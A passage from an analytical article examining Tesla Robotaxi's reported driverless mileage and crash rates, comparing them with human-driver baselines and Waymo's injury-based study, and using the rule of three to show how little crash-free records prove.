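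| More than 3.3 million | 21 October 2026 | Driverless miles |
| More than 10 million | 2 December 2026 | "Autonomous" miles, which Tesla did not define |

The 380,000 miles in Tesla's July statement appear to have been driverless, though Tesla did not say so outright. According to IT之家's list, the six cities the statement referred to were the ones in Texas and Florida with driverless service, and the total was less than a sixth of the paid miles at the same date. The remaining 2 million or so paid miles must have come from cars with employees in them, in Austin and probably the Bay Area, so the statement leaves out most of the service's history.

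The jump from nearly 2 million driverless miles at the end of September to 3.3 million three weeks later is plausible despite its size. It implies about 62,000 miles a day. Tesla's cars were driving about 230,000 miles a day by early December, nearly three times the rate of six weeks earlier, which puts the October rate at around 80,000.

Kothari noted that Tesla had not made clear whether its total of 10 million miles included supervised rides or testing before the service opened. If daily mileage rose steadily from 80,000 to 230,000 over those six weeks, the cars added about 6.5 million miles to their earlier 3.3 million, bringing the total to 9.8 million. The 10 million could therefore consist almost entirely of driverless miles. Adding the 2 million or more miles driven with staff aboard would bring the total well above 10 million.

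### One crash per 55,000 miles

The best-known estimate of Robotaxi's crash rate comes from Electrek's January 2026 article *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Electrek read a total of about 500,000 miles off a chart in Tesla's results and divided it by the nine crashes that Tesla had reported from July to November 2025, which gives one crash about every 55,000 miles. Electrek wrote that human drivers in the United States average about 500,000 miles per police-reported crash, and perhaps 200,000 once unreported crashes are included. By these figures, Robotaxi crashed about nine times as often as human drivers on the first baseline and between three and four times as often on the second.

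A month later Fortune (2026) counted 14 Robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. It compared this with Tesla's own baseline of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average American driver. At that rate, a human driver would have had about four collisions over the same distance.

The mileage was uncertain from the start. Fortune put the total through November at about 700,000 miles, while Electrek put it at 500,000. Using Fortune's total would change the January estimate to one crash per 78,000 miles. That total counts only paid miles, but Tesla has to report crashes whether or not a passenger is paying. If 40% of the driving was without a paying passenger, the cars covered about 1.2 million miles by November and crashed once every 130,000 miles.

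The human baselines also have problems. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million police-reported crashes, or one every 530,000 miles or so. But a robotaxi company reports every crash involving any of its cars, and the average crash involves 1.7 vehicles, so the comparable figure for a typical driver is one crash about every 310,000 miles. Surveys suggest that about a quarter of damage-only crashes are never reported to the police, and that another quarter or so are reported but never recorded. Including these crashes lowers the figure to somewhat under 200,000 miles, so Electrek's lower baseline is much the better of the two.

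Even that baseline leaves out many events that Tesla had to report, such as a pedicab brushing a car's mirror at a red light, which few drivers would count as a crash. Excluding collisions in which someone else hit a Tesla would also be unfair, because the baselines include collisions in which other people hit careful human drivers.

Road type also affects the comparison. Americans do much of their driving on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, while Robotaxi kept mostly to city streets. When explaining its own "U.S. average" for major collisions, Tesla acknowledges that the national databases don't separate highways from other roads in a way that is directly comparable with its data.

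Electrek's best argument was that every car in its sample had a monitor aboard, an employee whose job was to prevent crashes, so the software alone might have done worse. This is right for crashes into chains and poles, but a monitor can do little about an SUV approaching from behind.

Motorhead's newer figures show 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles for driverless cars, or about one every 83,000 miles. That is a lower rate than the one per 55,000 miles based on Electrek's count of nine crashes, but chance alone could explain the difference. With so few crashes, the 95% range for the true rate runs from one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000 using Motorhead's figures, and from one per 29,000 to one per 121,000 using Electrek's.

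Motorhead also wrote that crashes had grown faster than miles, and Tesla's totals do not bear this out. Up to July the driverless cars had nine reported crashes in roughly 380,000 miles, or one per 42,000. In August and September they had 15 in about 1.6 million, or one per 107,000. The number of crashes rose because the cars were driving so much more. (This assumes that the July and September totals count the same kind of miles, which Tesla has not confirmed.)

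The driverless cars still crashed once every 83,000 miles, more than twice the human rate implied by either baseline of one crash per 200,000 miles. Most of these crashes were too minor to hurt anyone, so the data are not enough to determine whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo's researchers deal with several of these problems by counting crashes that caused an injury, inflated an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury, instead of counting every contact. In work published in 2025, they compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver with police records of human drivers in the same cities. They excluded freeways and adjusted for unreported injuries. They found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

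Waymo's employees did the study, so the choice of benchmark deserves scrutiny. But the study excludes clipped mirrors on both sides of the comparison, and it compares driving on similar streets. Waymo also has far more data than Tesla, and had passed 200 million miles by August 2026, Kothari reported.

The same approach, applied to Tesla's driverless cars up to September, would set aside most of the 24 crashes and leave one injury crash in nearly 2 million miles. One crash in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one injury crash per 360,000 miles to one per 79 million. That record is too short to show whether Tesla's cars are much safer than human drivers or no safer. A proper comparison would also need the injury rate of human drivers on the streets where Robotaxi operates.

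### What no serious crashes can prove

In July 2026 Tesla described its 380,000 miles as free of major accidents caused by its cars. Statisticians have a simple way to test how much such a record proves, called the rule of three. If serious crashes occur at random, at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If serious crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a serious crash, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 380,000 miles, that limit is about one serious crash per 127,000 miles.

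The record Tesla described is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that had a serious crash every 127,000 miles would still have a 5% chance of producing it. Such a fleet would be far more dangerous than human drivers, who by Tesla's own baseline have even minor collisions only once every 229,000 miles. Tesla also counted only accidents that its cars caused, which leaves out serious crashes that another driver caused but a better robotaxi might have avoided.

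The crash record shows much less about the evening. If 300,000 of the miles came after 4 May and were spread evenly between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., about 44% of them would fall after 3 p.m., the assumed earlier closing time. Only about 7% would fall between the end of twilight and 10 p.m., because it got dark late at that time of year.

| Driving without a serious crash | Miles | Rate it cannot rule out |
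|---|---|---|
| All driverless miles to July | 380,000 | One per 127,000 miles |
| After 3 p.m., from 4 May | 131,000 | One per 44,000 miles |
| After dark, from 4 May | 21,000 | One per 7,000 miles |
| After dark on the first evening, at most | 350 | One per 117 miles |

The driverless record to July was not enough to rule out a rate of one serious crash per 7,000 miles. That rate would be atrocious, and after months of night driving with monitors, nobody had reason to think Tesla's cars were that bad.

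Comparing death rates takes far more driving. Americans have about one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, which would take Tesla nearly three years at its early-December pace. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles. Even if the first 10 million miles had no deaths, that record would be compatible with a rate as high as one per 3.3 million miles, about 24 times the human average.

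The human death rate is higher at night, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Roughly half of American road deaths happen in the dark, during perhaps a quarter of all driving, which is a rate of one death per 40 million miles. To show a lower rate, Tesla would need to drive 120 million night miles without a death. If a quarter of its driving is after dark, that would take almost six years at the December pace, though much less if the fleet keeps growing. The calculation also depends on every version of the software being equally safe, and the software will change many times over those years.
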